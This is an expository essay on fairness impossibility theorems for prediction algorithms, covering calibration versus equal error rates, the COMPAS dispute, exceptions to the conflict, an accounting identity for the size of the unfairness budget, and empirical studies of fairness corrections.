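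Another approach is to remove the group from the model's internal representation of each person, so that nothing downstream can depend on it. Smola and Smola show that this has a limit too. The average difference between the two groups' representations is equal to

*p*<sub>A</sub> × (difference among positives) + (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × (difference among negatives) + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (difference between B's positives and B's negatives).

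Suppose training makes the groups look alike overall, among positives and among negatives. The overall difference between the groups then equals the gap in base rates times the difference between positives and negatives, and it must be zero. Since the base rates differ, the model cannot distinguish positives from negatives, so it can no longer predict anything. Removing only some of the group information leaves some predictive power, but the wider the gap in base rates, the more fairness the developer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

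Smola and Smola conclude that unfairness comes from the data, not the algorithm. This is true of the unfairness their theorems make unavoidable, but an algorithm can add more, for instance by using a stricter cutoff for one group when the groups' data are identical.

### The No-Free-Fairness results

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three more impossibility results about a conflict between good overall performance and equal performance across groups. They do not involve calibration, and only one holds for every decision rule.

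Roughly, that result implies that if one group is hard to predict, a procedure that performs equally well in every group can do no better on everybody else. The procedure in the running example is wrong about 30 percent of people in A and 12 percent in B. If no procedure could do better in A, the only way to equalize these figures would be to make worse decisions in B until 30 percent are wrong there too. This would raise the overall share of wrong decisions from 21 to 30 percent. Than's summary of the theorem, that every decision rule is "either bad or unfair", is too strong, because the most accurate rule can perform equally well in both groups if they are equally hard to predict.

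The theorem also implies less about error-rate balance than the paper suggests. The paper proposes to cover false negative rates by counting each missed positive as a cost and averaging over the group. But that average is the false negative rate multiplied by the base rate, so groups A and B have average costs of 0.15 and 0.06 even though both have a false negative rate of 30 percent.

The other two results do depend on how a developer builds the model. One concerns learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. Than proves that for any learning method, the expected ratio between the groups' costs is at least 1/4 in some cases. The ratio's denominator has a minimum value to avoid dividing by very small costs. A ratio of 1 means equal costs, so this bound alone doesn't show that either group does worse.

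The last result concerns models that are too limited to make accurate predictions for some subgroup. More data cannot fix this, but a more flexible model could. Than suggests that this limitation may explain some of the bias in language models. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates would remain even for a model with unlimited data and flexibility, as long as some outcomes stayed uncertain. *No-Free-Fairness* gives other reasons a model might serve one group worse than another, but the argument from the table of counts does not depend on them.

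### Humans and models together

If a model decides the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to a person, the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the person's decisions. Raghavan discusses classifiers with three possible outputs: yes, no and "defer to a human". In theory, such a classifier can meet every criterion on the cases it decides itself, as long as it picks cases in which the two groups have the same base rate. This may be difficult in practice.

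In the running example, the conflict moves to the cases that the human decides. Suppose the classifier decides 500 cases from each group, with 150 positives in each set, so that both base rates are 30 percent. The human gets the other 500 from each group, which include 350 of A's positives but only 50 of B's, so the base rates are 70 and 10 percent. The gap is 60 percentage points among the human's cases, compared with 30 in the full population. The classifier's record looks fair because the human decides the cases where the groups' base rates differ most.

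A procedure can also meet one criterion at each stage. Raghavan describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which an algorithm gives calibrated scores, a person applies a cutoff to them, and the resulting decisions have equal error rates across groups. For example, suppose everyone in group A scores 0.7 or 0.3 and everyone in group B scores 0.37 or 0.10. With suitable numbers of people at each score, the scores are calibrated (after rounding), and a cutoff of 0.35 produces false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent in both groups.

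The theorems apply to both stages. The scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions. The decisions have equal error rates, but a flag is correct 70 percent of the time in group A and 37 percent in group B. The arrangement also works only if the person applies the cutoff mechanically, as Raghavan points out, and a judge who can see a defendant's group has a reason to depart from it.

Morgan and Pass formalized that reason as a theorem. They consider a decision-maker who sees a classifier's output and the person's group, and whose payoff depends only on the decision and the actual outcome. The classifier is fair in their sense if people with the same outcome get each output at nearly the same rate in both groups. The decision-maker can act fairly if, whatever the payoffs are, ignoring the group never reduces the decision-maker's payoff by much. When base rates differ substantially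 and the classifier makes errors, these two conditions cannot both hold, so a fair classifier gives a rational decision-maker an incentive to discriminate under some payoffs.

Their proof uses a choice between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays off only for people with a particular outcome. In the running example, suppose releasing a defendant is worth 1 if no arrest follows and 0 otherwise, while detention is always worth 0.5. If a classifier has error rates of 30 percent in both groups, releasing a flagged person is worth 0.30 on average in A and 0.63 in B. A judge who wants the best results will therefore detain flagged people from A and release flagged people from B, even though the classifier gave them the same label.

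Even if the classifier's rates for people with the same outcome differ between A and B by no more than a factor of 1.2, Morgan and Pass's theorem still guarantees that under some payoffs a decision-maker who ignores the group loses more than 3 percent in at least some cases.

The incentive exists only for some payoffs. If detention were worth 0.65, the judge would detain everyone with a flag and release everyone without one, in both groups. Morgan and Pass's claim that a rational decision-maker "is forced to be discriminatory" therefore holds only when the payoffs make it useful to know the group. A classifier whose outputs are equally reliable in both groups would remove the incentive whatever the payoffs, but its error rates would differ between the groups.

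## When does the conflict disappear?

The proofs apply only when base rates differ between groups, some decisions are wrong, the outcome is yes-or-no, and the two criteria apply to the same output. If one of these conditions fails, calibration and equal error rates can sometimes both hold.

### Equal base rates

If two groups have the same base rate, a procedure can produce the same table of counts for both and so satisfy every outcome-level criterion. But whether base rates are equal depends on which outcome people choose and how they record it. Courts, for example, usually know about arrests rather than the crimes they care about.

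Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, and that a procedure flags 300 of those 400 and 100 of the other 600. The two tables are identical. Now suppose that police arrest 80 percent of those who reoffend in the first neighborhood and 40 percent in the second, whether or not they have a flag, and arrest nobody else. The same flags then produce two sets of figures:

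| | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, counting crimes | 40% | 40% |
| Base rate, counting arrests | 32% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value, counting crimes | 75% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value, counting arrests | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 23.5% | 33.3% |

The false negative rate is 25 percent throughout. The procedure looks harsher on the second neighborhood when judged by arrests, because more of the people it correctly flagged there were never caught. An auditor who adjusted the flags to remove that apparent gap would create a real difference in how the procedure treats people who commit no crime.

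ProPublica's base rates of 51 and 39 percent could reflect equal rates of reoffending if police were about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black defendant who reoffended as a white one. Arrest records can't show whether they were. Elzayn and Goldin list mismeasured outcomes among the sources of unfairness that their criteria can miss.

A court could also predict a different outcome, such as a missed court date, if the groups differed less on it. That would ease the conflict for that outcome, but a judge worried about new crimes would have a prediction of the wrong outcome.

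### Perfect prediction

The conflict also disappears if a procedure makes no mistakes in either group. If it makes mistakes in only one group, the error rates are unequal. COMPAS was wrong about 35 percent of the people in ProPublica's table, and recent attempts to predict other life events have also been far from perfect.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 facts about them and their families at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcome,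 whether a child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, had an R² of 0.63.

For a calibrated score of a yes-or-no outcome, R² equals the average score of positives minus the average score of negatives. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires this difference to be 1 in both groups. In group A of the running example, it is 0.16.

The models used standard machine learning methods and data on only about 2,100 families, so newer methods or more data might do better. The complex models did only slightly better than a regression with a single predictor, with a median improvement in R² of 0.01.

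More data did not solve the problem in a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child within three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* that 147 researchers took part, some using government records on about six million people. The best model using those records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of its positive predictions were correct. The best model using a much smaller survey, which included a question about whether people intended to have children, identified 66 percent, and 91 percent of its positive predictions were correct. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra training data barely improved the records-based model.

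Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error comes from chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck determined births, and gave a model everything except the luck. Depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception, the model still missed between 1 and 17 percent of the people in the survey version who had a child. Better biological data might make some of this luck predictable, but the simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as losing a job or meeting a partner.

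Older language models did no better than conventional methods in these studies. A fine-tuned language model in the Dutch competition, which ended in 2024, scored 0.57 on a measure that combines the two percentages above, against 0.59 for the best conventional model. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models predicted the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries less accurately than ordinary regressions. Current models are much stronger and might get closer to the limit set by chance, but chance would still limit their accuracy.

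The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) similarly reported that machine learning did not significantly improve on classical methods for predicting deaths among older Americans, and that accuracy still differed between some population groups whichever model the researchers used. None of these studies concerns rearrest, but they give little reason to expect perfect predictions of human behavior.

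### No false positives

A procedure can make mistakes and still satisfy Chouldechova's three conditions if all its mistakes are missed positives. Suppose it flags 350 of the 500 positives in group A, 140 of the 200 in group B, and no negatives. Every flag is right, so the positive predictive value is 100 percent in both groups. The false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 30 percent in both. In Chouldechova's equation, the factor (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero, so the equation holds whatever the base rates are.

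The false omission rates still differ. Among people without a flag, 150 of 650 in A are positives, or 23 percent, compared with 60 of 860 in B, or 7 percent. Relying on the absence of a flag therefore carries more than three times the risk in A. The theorem for scores still applies too. If each person's score is the share of positives among people in the same group with the same flag status, negatives average 0.23 in A and 0.07 in B.

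A procedure with no false negatives has the opposite problem. Everyone it leaves unflagged is a negative, but when its false positive rates are equal across groups, its flags are less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. Both exceptions require certainty about some people, which may be realistic for a medical test that detects a parasite directly but is much less realistic for a prediction about what someone will do in two years.

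### Outcomes that are not yes-or-no

Many decisions depend on an amount, such as how much of a loan a person will repay. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can both hold for such outcomes, even when the groups have different averages and the predictions are imperfect.

Their example, put in terms of loans, has 1,000 borrowers who each repay some share of their loan, with the shares spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender knows only whether each person will repay more than half, and predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. Of the 500 people in the upper half, 450 live in cities and 50 in the countryside, and in the lower half these numbers are reversed. Within each half, how much people repay is unrelated to where they live. City borrowers therefore repay 70 percent on average and rural borrowers 30 percent.

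The predictions are calibrated within groups, because people with a score of 0.75 repay 75 percent on average in both places, and likewise for 0.25. They are also balanced, because everyone who repays 60 percent gets a score of 0.75 and everyone who repays 40 percent gets 0.25, wherever they live. But the predictions are far from perfect, with an average error of 0.125.

The example avoids the conflict because the groups differ only in how many people are in each half, and the lender knows for certain which half each person is in. The conflict returns if the lender uses a different cutoff to turn the amount repaid into a yes or no. Suppose a loan counts as a success only if the borrower repays more than three quarters of it. Half the people with the higher score succeed, and none of the others do, so the calibrated probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Among people who fail this test, the average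 probability is 0.41 in cities and 0.03 in the countryside.

Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility holds for amounts. The score must be calibrated for the population as a whole. As the outcome rises, one group's share of the people with that outcome must never change direction. And when two sets of people differ in their actual outcomes, their average scores must not differ by more than the outcomes do. Under these conditions, a score that is calibrated within groups and balanced at every outcome must be perfect, unless group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

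The loan example breaks the last condition. People who repay 49 and 51 percent differ by only 0.02 in outcome but by 0.5 in score. The condition is plausible because predictions usually vary less than the outcomes they predict, but Elzayn and Goldin note that whether it holds depends on how a developer builds the model, for example on how strongly training discourages extreme predictions.

### Disputed outcomes, and decisions that change them

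People can disagree about what a decision should predict. A university might care about first-year grades, graduation or what students do afterward. Each outcome has its own table and base rates, and the theorem applies to every outcome for which the groups' base rates differ and the procedure makes mistakes. Disagreement makes perfect prediction harder, because a single yes-or-no decision can't correctly predict both outcomes if they differ for even one applicant.

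The theorem does not apply when no fact could show a decision to be right or wrong, as perhaps with a literary prize, because there are then no base rates or error rates. Checking the prize jury for errors would require a standard, such as a second jury's verdict. The theorem would then apply to how well the first jury predicted that verdict.

Decisions can also change the outcome. In the running example, the procedure flags 500 people in group A, of whom 350 would be arrested again if released. Suppose the court detains everyone flagged in both groups and this prevents all their rearrests. The records then contain no correct flags. The positive predictive value is 0 percent and the false negative rate 100 percent in both groups, while the false positive rate is 59 percent in A and 21 percent in B. These figures are arithmetically consistent, but an auditor cannot use them to judge how well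 the procedure predicts.

A more useful outcome is whether a person would have been arrested if released. With that definition, the original table applies again, and so does the conflict. But nobody can observe this outcome for people in detention, so an auditor has to estimate part of the table. The same problem arises for loan applicants whom a bank turns down.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

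Reich and Vijaykumar's *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) is the source of the two-stage arrangement that Raghavan describes, in which calibrated scores lead to decisions with equal error rates.

Here is a small case with 50 people in each group and a court that flags everyone whose score is above zero:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 40 | 10 |
| Negatives | 10 | 40 |
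| People with a nonzero score | 42 | 18 |
| Their score | 40/42, or 0.95 | 10/18, or 0.56 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 56% |

Everyone else has a score of 0 and is a negative, so the scores are calibrated. In each group, all the positives and a fifth of the negatives have nonzero scores, so the error rates are equal. As in the earlier example, the flags are not equally reliable and the scores fail both balance conditions.

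The result also depends on the cutoff. If the court flagged only people with scores above 0.6, it would flag nobody in group 2 and miss all 10 of that group's positives.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from applying a cutoff to calibrated scores if and only if, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cutoff among flagged people and below it among unflagged people. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the cutoff is 0.5. Every flagged person then scores at least 0.5, so their average score is also at least 0.5, and calibration makes that average equal to their share of positives. For the other direction, we can give each flagged person a score equal to the share of positives among flagged people in their group, and do the same for unflagged people.

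Equal error rates then require sufficiently informative data. For groups A and B and a cutoff of 0.4, the data must make it possible to catch more than 44 percent of positives in each group while flagging only 17 percent of negatives. More informative data allows more combinations of error rates, so deleting information can rule out a solution.

They tested the method on COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used a US household survey to simulate a lender predicting who could pay their bills. The most accurate model approved 80 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66 percent of those with less. Their method approved 73 percent of both groups, kept the scores calibrated and slightly increased the lender's losses. When they instead dropped sensitive information from the data, the approval rates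 fell to 60 and 52 percent and the lender lost more money. In this test they equalized only the approval rates of creditworthy people, and the false positive rates still differed, at 30 and 34 percent.

A drawback of the method is that two people with identical files can get different treatment, because it starts from the most accurate scores available and moves some people at random to other scores.

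Whether this settles the COMPAS dispute depends on who uses which output. It would work for a judge who sees the scores, but a prison official who later sees only the flag would be misled if they assumed it meant the same thing for everyone.

Someone could instead want the flags to be equally reliable across groups. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, take this to mean equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates, and show how to make the best decisions under that requirement. A single cutoff generally fails to meet the requirement, even when every score is the person's true probability, so their solution uses a separate rule for each group and may decide some cases at random.

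The resulting error rates can be very unequal. Suppose that in the running example, positives had to make up 70 percent of flagged people and 7.5 percent of the rest in A, as they do in B. The procedure would have to flag 68 percent of A and 20 percent of B, if A's scores were accurate enough to allow it. A's false positive rate would then be 41 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in B, and its false negative rate would be 5 percent, compared with 30 percent in B.

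### Weaker criteria

A developer could keep calibration and ask for only one kind of balance. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that this is possible, but that the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

The running example shows how much information this can waste. The calibrated scores of positives average 0.58 in A and 0.51 in B. A developer could lower A's average without losing calibration by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in A with A's base rate, 0.5. Closing the gap between positives would mean doing this to 84 percent of A. The gap between the groups' negatives would grow from 0.30 to 0.37, and nobody in B would benefit.

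Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead require both kinds of balance and replace calibration with a weaker criterion they call Spanning. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a quarter of a group's members are positives and everyone in the group has a score above 0.25, the procedure overestimates the group's risk and violates Spanning.

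Spanning still has one attractive feature of calibration, which is that a procedure satisfying it for every possible grouping of people would have to be perfect. This is because a group can consist of one person, whose base rate is either 0 or 1. Requiring only that each score mean the same thing in both groups does not guarantee this. If everyone has a different score, no two people can be compared, so the requirement holds however inaccurate the scores are.

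Unlike calibration, Spanning can hold alongside balance when base rates differ. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, the base rates are 1/3 and 2/3, and in both groups every positive scores 2/3 and every negative scores 1/3. Anyone who saw these scores could identify every positive, which makes the example less impressive. Their yes-or-no example has no false positives, so it already satisfies Chouldechova's conditions.

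If a procedure has false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent in both group A and group B, and each flag counts as a score of 1 and its absence as 0, then both balance and Spanning hold. Flags are still right 70 percent of the time in A and 37 percent in B. For yes-or-no decisions, Spanning rules out little more than flagging everyone or no one in a group. Nielsen and Stewart admit that the criterion is weak on its own and don't propose it as sufficient for fairness. In response to the worry that developers could game it, they say that balance must hold too. But the procedure above passes both tests and still has the gap in reliability that Northpointe considered unfair.

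### Which criteria fit together

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, mapped the combinations of seven criteria for yes-or-no decisions. Each criterion requires the groups to have the same share of flagged people, false negative rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value, false omission rate, overall accuracy, or ratio of missed positives to false positives.

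They found that any two of the seven can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three, and no set of four. Once the base rates are known, each group's table has two numbers left to vary, which makes four in all. Each criterion normally fixes one of them, so four criteria leave no freedom unless one follows from the others. These are the five sets of three, with the reason each is possible:

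| Equal in both groups | How this can happen |
|---|---|
| Share flagged, false negative rate, false positive rate | The decisions carry no information about the outcome |
| False negative rate, false positive rate, overall accuracy | The two error rates equal each other, such as 30% and 30% |
| False negative rate, positive predictive value, ratio of missed positives to false positives | The first two imply the third, as in the running example |
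| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of missed positives to false positives | The first two imply the third |
| Positive predictive value, false omission rate, overall accuracy | Decisions are right equally often for flagged and unflagged people |

The list does not include the combination at the center of the COMPAS dispute: equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. Defrance and De Bie count a combination as possible only if every cell of the table can take a range of values, which excludes procedures with no false positives. Their definition still allows decisions that are no better than random, which is why the first set is on the list.

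Neither this map nor the theorems cover process-level criteria, but requiring those criteria together with the ones the theorems do cover can create new conflicts. Defrance and De Bie cite a 2023 theorem by Beigang about combining equal error rates and predictive parity with counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

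For yes-or-no outcomes, training matters to these exceptions only because it affects accuracy. A more accurate model might come closer to perfect prediction, identify some positives with certainty, or make Reich and Vijaykumar's arrangement possible where it was not before. When the outcome is an amount, the pattern of the model's errors matters as well as their size.

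## How large is the conflict, and do better predictions shrink it?

The theorems show that some gap between the groups must remain, but a gap of one percentage point would matter much less than a gap of twenty. The size of the gap depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much the rate of the outcome differs between the two groups. Elzayn and Goldin's total unfairness budget combines both in one equation.

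### The accounting identity

The equation applies to any score that is calibrated for the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group. Miscalibration at a given score is the share of positives among A's members with that score minus the share among B's. Imbalance for a given outcome is the average score of A's members with that outcome minus the average for B's.

The weight of a gap at a given score is the fraction of the population with that score, times A's share of those people, times B's share. For a gap at a given outcome, it is the same product for the people with that outcome. Gaps therefore have the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented, while a gap at a score that hardly anyone in B receives has almost none.

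The identity is

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of positives − A's share of negatives).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The right-hand side is the budget.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we sort a population into subgroups, the covariance of two quantities is the average covariance inside the subgroups plus the covariance between the subgroups' averages. Let *p* be the base rate of the whole population, *x* the average score of all negatives, *y* the average score of all positives, and *D* the difference in A's shares.

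1. The covariance between being a positive and belonging to A is *p*(1 − *p*)*D*. Sort people by score. The covariance inside the scores adds up to the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, so the rest is the covariance between the score and belonging to A.
2. Sort people by outcome to split that second covariance. The part inside the outcomes adds up to the weighted imbalance, and the rest is *p*(1 − *p*)(*y* − *x*)*D*.
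3. The two weighted sums therefore add up to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − (*y* − *x*))*D*. For a calibrated score, *y* − *x* is the R² of the predictions, and *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − R²) is their mean squared error.

### The budget in numbers

For yes-or-no decisions, everyone with the same label gets the same score, which is the share of positives among all people with that label. In the running example, the scores are 0.70 for flagged people and 0.16 for the rest. Miscalibration consists of the gaps in positive predictive value and false omission rate. Imbalance consists of the gaps in the two error rates, each multiplied by 0.54, the difference between the two scores.

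Group A makes up 71 percent of the positives and 38 percent of the negatives, a difference of 0.33. The mean squared error is 0.162, so the contributions from the gaps between the groups must total 0.0533. Flags are equally reliable in both groups and the procedure misses equal shares of positives, so the whole total comes from the gap in false omission rates, which contributes 0.0346, and the gap in false positive rates, which contributes 0.0186.

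The table compares this with other ways of treating the same people, and with COMPAS on ProPublica's counts:

| | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.162 | 0.0346 | 0.0186 | 0.0533 |
| Error rates of 30% in both groups | 0.194 | 0.0639 | 0 | 0.0639 |
| Separate scores for each group, calibrated in both | 0.154 | 0 | 0.0507 | 0.0507 |
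| COMPAS flags | 0.226 | 0.0116 | 0.0147 | 0.0263 |

Equalizing the error rates turns the whole budget into miscalibration. It also makes the budget larger, because the extra false positives in B make the flags less informative. If we instead calibrate the scores in each group, the whole budget becomes imbalance and shrinks slightly, because the scores now account for how group membership predicts the outcome.

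COMPAS has a smaller budget than the running example even though its predictions are worse. Black defendants make up 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one, so *D* is only 0.12. The budget would have been 0.029 if everyone had received the same score, and COMPAS's flags reduce it by just 9 percent.

The split is also more even than the public dispute suggested. COMPAS's error rates differ by about 20 points, while its positive predictive values differ by 4 points and its false omission rates by 6. Yet the two smaller gaps use up 44 percent of the budget. This is because a COMPAS flag separates people poorly. Positives make up 62 percent of flagged people and 32 percent of unflagged people, and the identity scales down the error-rate gaps accordingly.

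### What the total leaves out

The gaps in the identity have signs, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 each have 400 positives, and that a prejudiced official flags members of the first group on weaker evidence:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 80% |
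| False omission rate | 10% | 23% |

The base rates are equal, so the budget is zero, yet the weighted imbalance is +0.036 and the weighted miscalibration is −0.036. Neither gap is unavoidable when base rates are equal. The budget is therefore only a minimum for the combined size of the gaps, and a procedure can be much more unfair than its budget requires.

Budgets are also hard to compare between populations. If B made up only 1 percent of the people in the running example, with the same error rates, the budget would fall from 0.053 to about 0.002, even though negatives in A would still be four times as likely as negatives in B to be flagged.

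Elzayn and Goldin call the identity descriptive, because it does not determine which split is right. The weights come from the algebra, and someone who cares mostly about innocent people being detained has no reason to adopt them.

### Fairness corrections in practice

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which concern income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model without the group variable, starting with one feature and adding more. The total of the two weighted sums stayed close to the predicted budget and shrank as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a theorem, the close match mainly shows that estimation error is small in samples of ordinary size.

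Their second experiment is more informative, because the identity does not determine how existing fairness methods will affect accuracy. They ran nine methods from two widely used toolkits. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. As the researchers increased a model's penalty for imbalance, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total both grew. On COMPAS, penalizing only the imbalance among positives reversed the direction of the imbalance among negatives. On some other datasets, both imbalances shrank.

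*On Fairness and Calibration* describes a way to equalize one error rate while keeping calibration, which is to randomize some of the better-predicted group's scores. This also enlarges the budget. In the running example, closing the gap between positives this way raises the budget from 0.051 to 0.056, and the whole budget is then imbalance among negatives.

Sometimes even this is impossible. The researchers could not equalize average scores on COMPAS among people with no new arrest, and ProPublica's counts show why. If we turn the flags into calibrated scores for each group, Black defendants with no new arrest average 0.48. The least informative calibrated score gives every white defendant the white base rate, 0.39, so even discarding all information about white defendants would leave their average below 0.48.

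Results on the other two datasets were mixed. For income predictions, the method equalized false negatives between men and women but widened the gap in false positives. For heart disease predictions, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already about equal for middle-aged people and seniors, so there was little to correct. For COMPAS, the researchers concluded that the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative features.

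The loss falls on the better-predicted group even without calibration. Smola and Smola looked for the most informative decisions with exactly equal error rates on ten random splits each of COMPAS and two income datasets. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict lost nothing compared with the best single cutoff for that group, while the other group lost its advantage.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests one common correction more broadly, in eight evaluations that include criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The correction chooses separate cutoffs for each group after training. When Narla used it to equalize the share of people flagged, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. For farm loans, one model's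 gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small determined the reported gaps. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The evidence at the low end comes from four cases in two lending datasets, so the warning about correcting models that are already nearly fair is plausible but weakly supported. The eight evaluations also draw on only seven independent sources of data.

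Narla's lending results show that a correction can equalize flag rates in an unhelpful way. Before the correction, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterward the ratio was close to 1, but the share flagged in every quarter had risen from less than 4 percent to about 40 percent, even though only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted.

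The accuracy losses varied widely. On one set of law school data, three models each closed at least 96 percent of the gap but lost 16, 15 and 1 percentage points of accuracy. These figures do not translate directly into changes in the budget, because the correction also switched the models to an objective that gives equal weight to accuracy among positives and among negatives. The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide to mean squared error as the identity uses it. A lender who predicts that nobody will default is right about 80 percent of these borrowers, but the prediction carries no information, so the budget is as large as it can be. Narla did not measure calibration, so the study does not show how much the corrections reduced reliability.

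### Allowing small gaps

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that practitioners rarely need exact equality and asked how often several criteria can hold at once within a small tolerance.

They first counted the possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. When they allowed no difference between the groups on these measures, combinations existed only if base rates were equal. When they allowed differences of up to 5 points, many combinations existed for base rates less than 20 points apart, and more existed when flags were more reliable.

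They also derived a formula for a different set of criteria, in which overall accuracy replaces positive predictive value. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by *d*, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the three criteria is

4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*²,

as long as γ is no more than half of *d*. With a tolerance of 5 points, this is 100 percent for base rates 10 points apart and 56 percent for groups A and B. But equal accuracy is much easier to combine with equal error rates than equal reliability is, so this formula says little about the COMPAS dispute.

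Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes screening in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race, they searched for a list of people to flag. The ratio between groups had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 on each of the three measures, and at most 70 percent of the flags could be correct. They found a list of at least one length that met these conditions for 29 of the 32 pairings.

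This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search program knew everyone's outcome when it chose the list. Bell and colleagues point out that for any list, some function would produce it, but as with perfect prediction, nobody knows that function in advance. Short lists also pass the test of similar false negative rates almost automatically. In the diabetes data, 62 percent of patients were positives, so a list of 5 percent of patients had to miss at least 92 percent of the positives. This made the false negative rates similar for men and women almost regardless of who was on the list.

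The search also left out the false omission rate. The running example shows how much can hide there. Here is a more accurate procedure for the same two groups, wrong about 15 percent of people instead of 21:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 325 of 500 | 140 of 200 |
| Negatives flagged | 41 of 500 | 27 of 800 |
| False negative rate | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.2% | 3.4% |
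| Positive predictive value | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| False omission rate | 27.6% | 7.2% |

The gap between the groups is at most 5 points on each of the three measures that Bell and colleagues used. On the fourth measure it is 20 points, and that measure accounts for 87 percent of the budget of 0.042. A court that released everyone who wasn't flagged would take nearly four times as much risk with group A as with the other group.

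The identity also gives a minimum accuracy for keeping all four gaps within 5 points. The weights for miscalibration add up to at most 0.25 and those for imbalance to 0.225, so gaps of that size can contribute at most 0.024. For groups A and B, the mean squared error would have to be at most 0.072, less than half its value in the running example. For COMPAS, the limit is 0.205, and the actual error is 0.226. Meeting these limits would not guarantee small gaps, but the comparison suggests that tolerances help most when base rates are fairly close, as Bell and colleagues also found.

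### What better predictions change

As a model improves, the budget shrinks in proportion to its mean squared error, and what remains tends to be imbalance. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) studied models trained only to predict well. They compared each model with the best possible predictor, which gives each person's exact chance of the outcome given the available data and their group. The model's average miscalibration is at most four times the square root of its excess mean squared error over that predictor.

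Imbalance has a floor instead. For the best possible predictor, average imbalance is at least

(share of the outcome's variance that remains unexplained) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate).

Suppose the scores calibrated separately for A and B were the best anyone could do. They leave 68 percent of the variance unexplained, and each group's base rate differs from the overall rate of 0.35 by 0.15, so the floor on the imbalance is 0.101. The actual imbalance, measured as each group's average distance from the overall average for people with the same outcome, is also 0.101.

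Liu and colleagues saw both effects when they predicted which of 48,842 American adults earned more than $50,000. With more training data, differences between groups in what a score meant shrank, approaching zero for race, but the imbalance did not shrink. Leaving race and sex out of the data made the scores only slightly less calibrated. This helps explain why a company that builds an ordinary risk score can usually defend it with Northpointe's test but struggles to defend it with ProPublica's.

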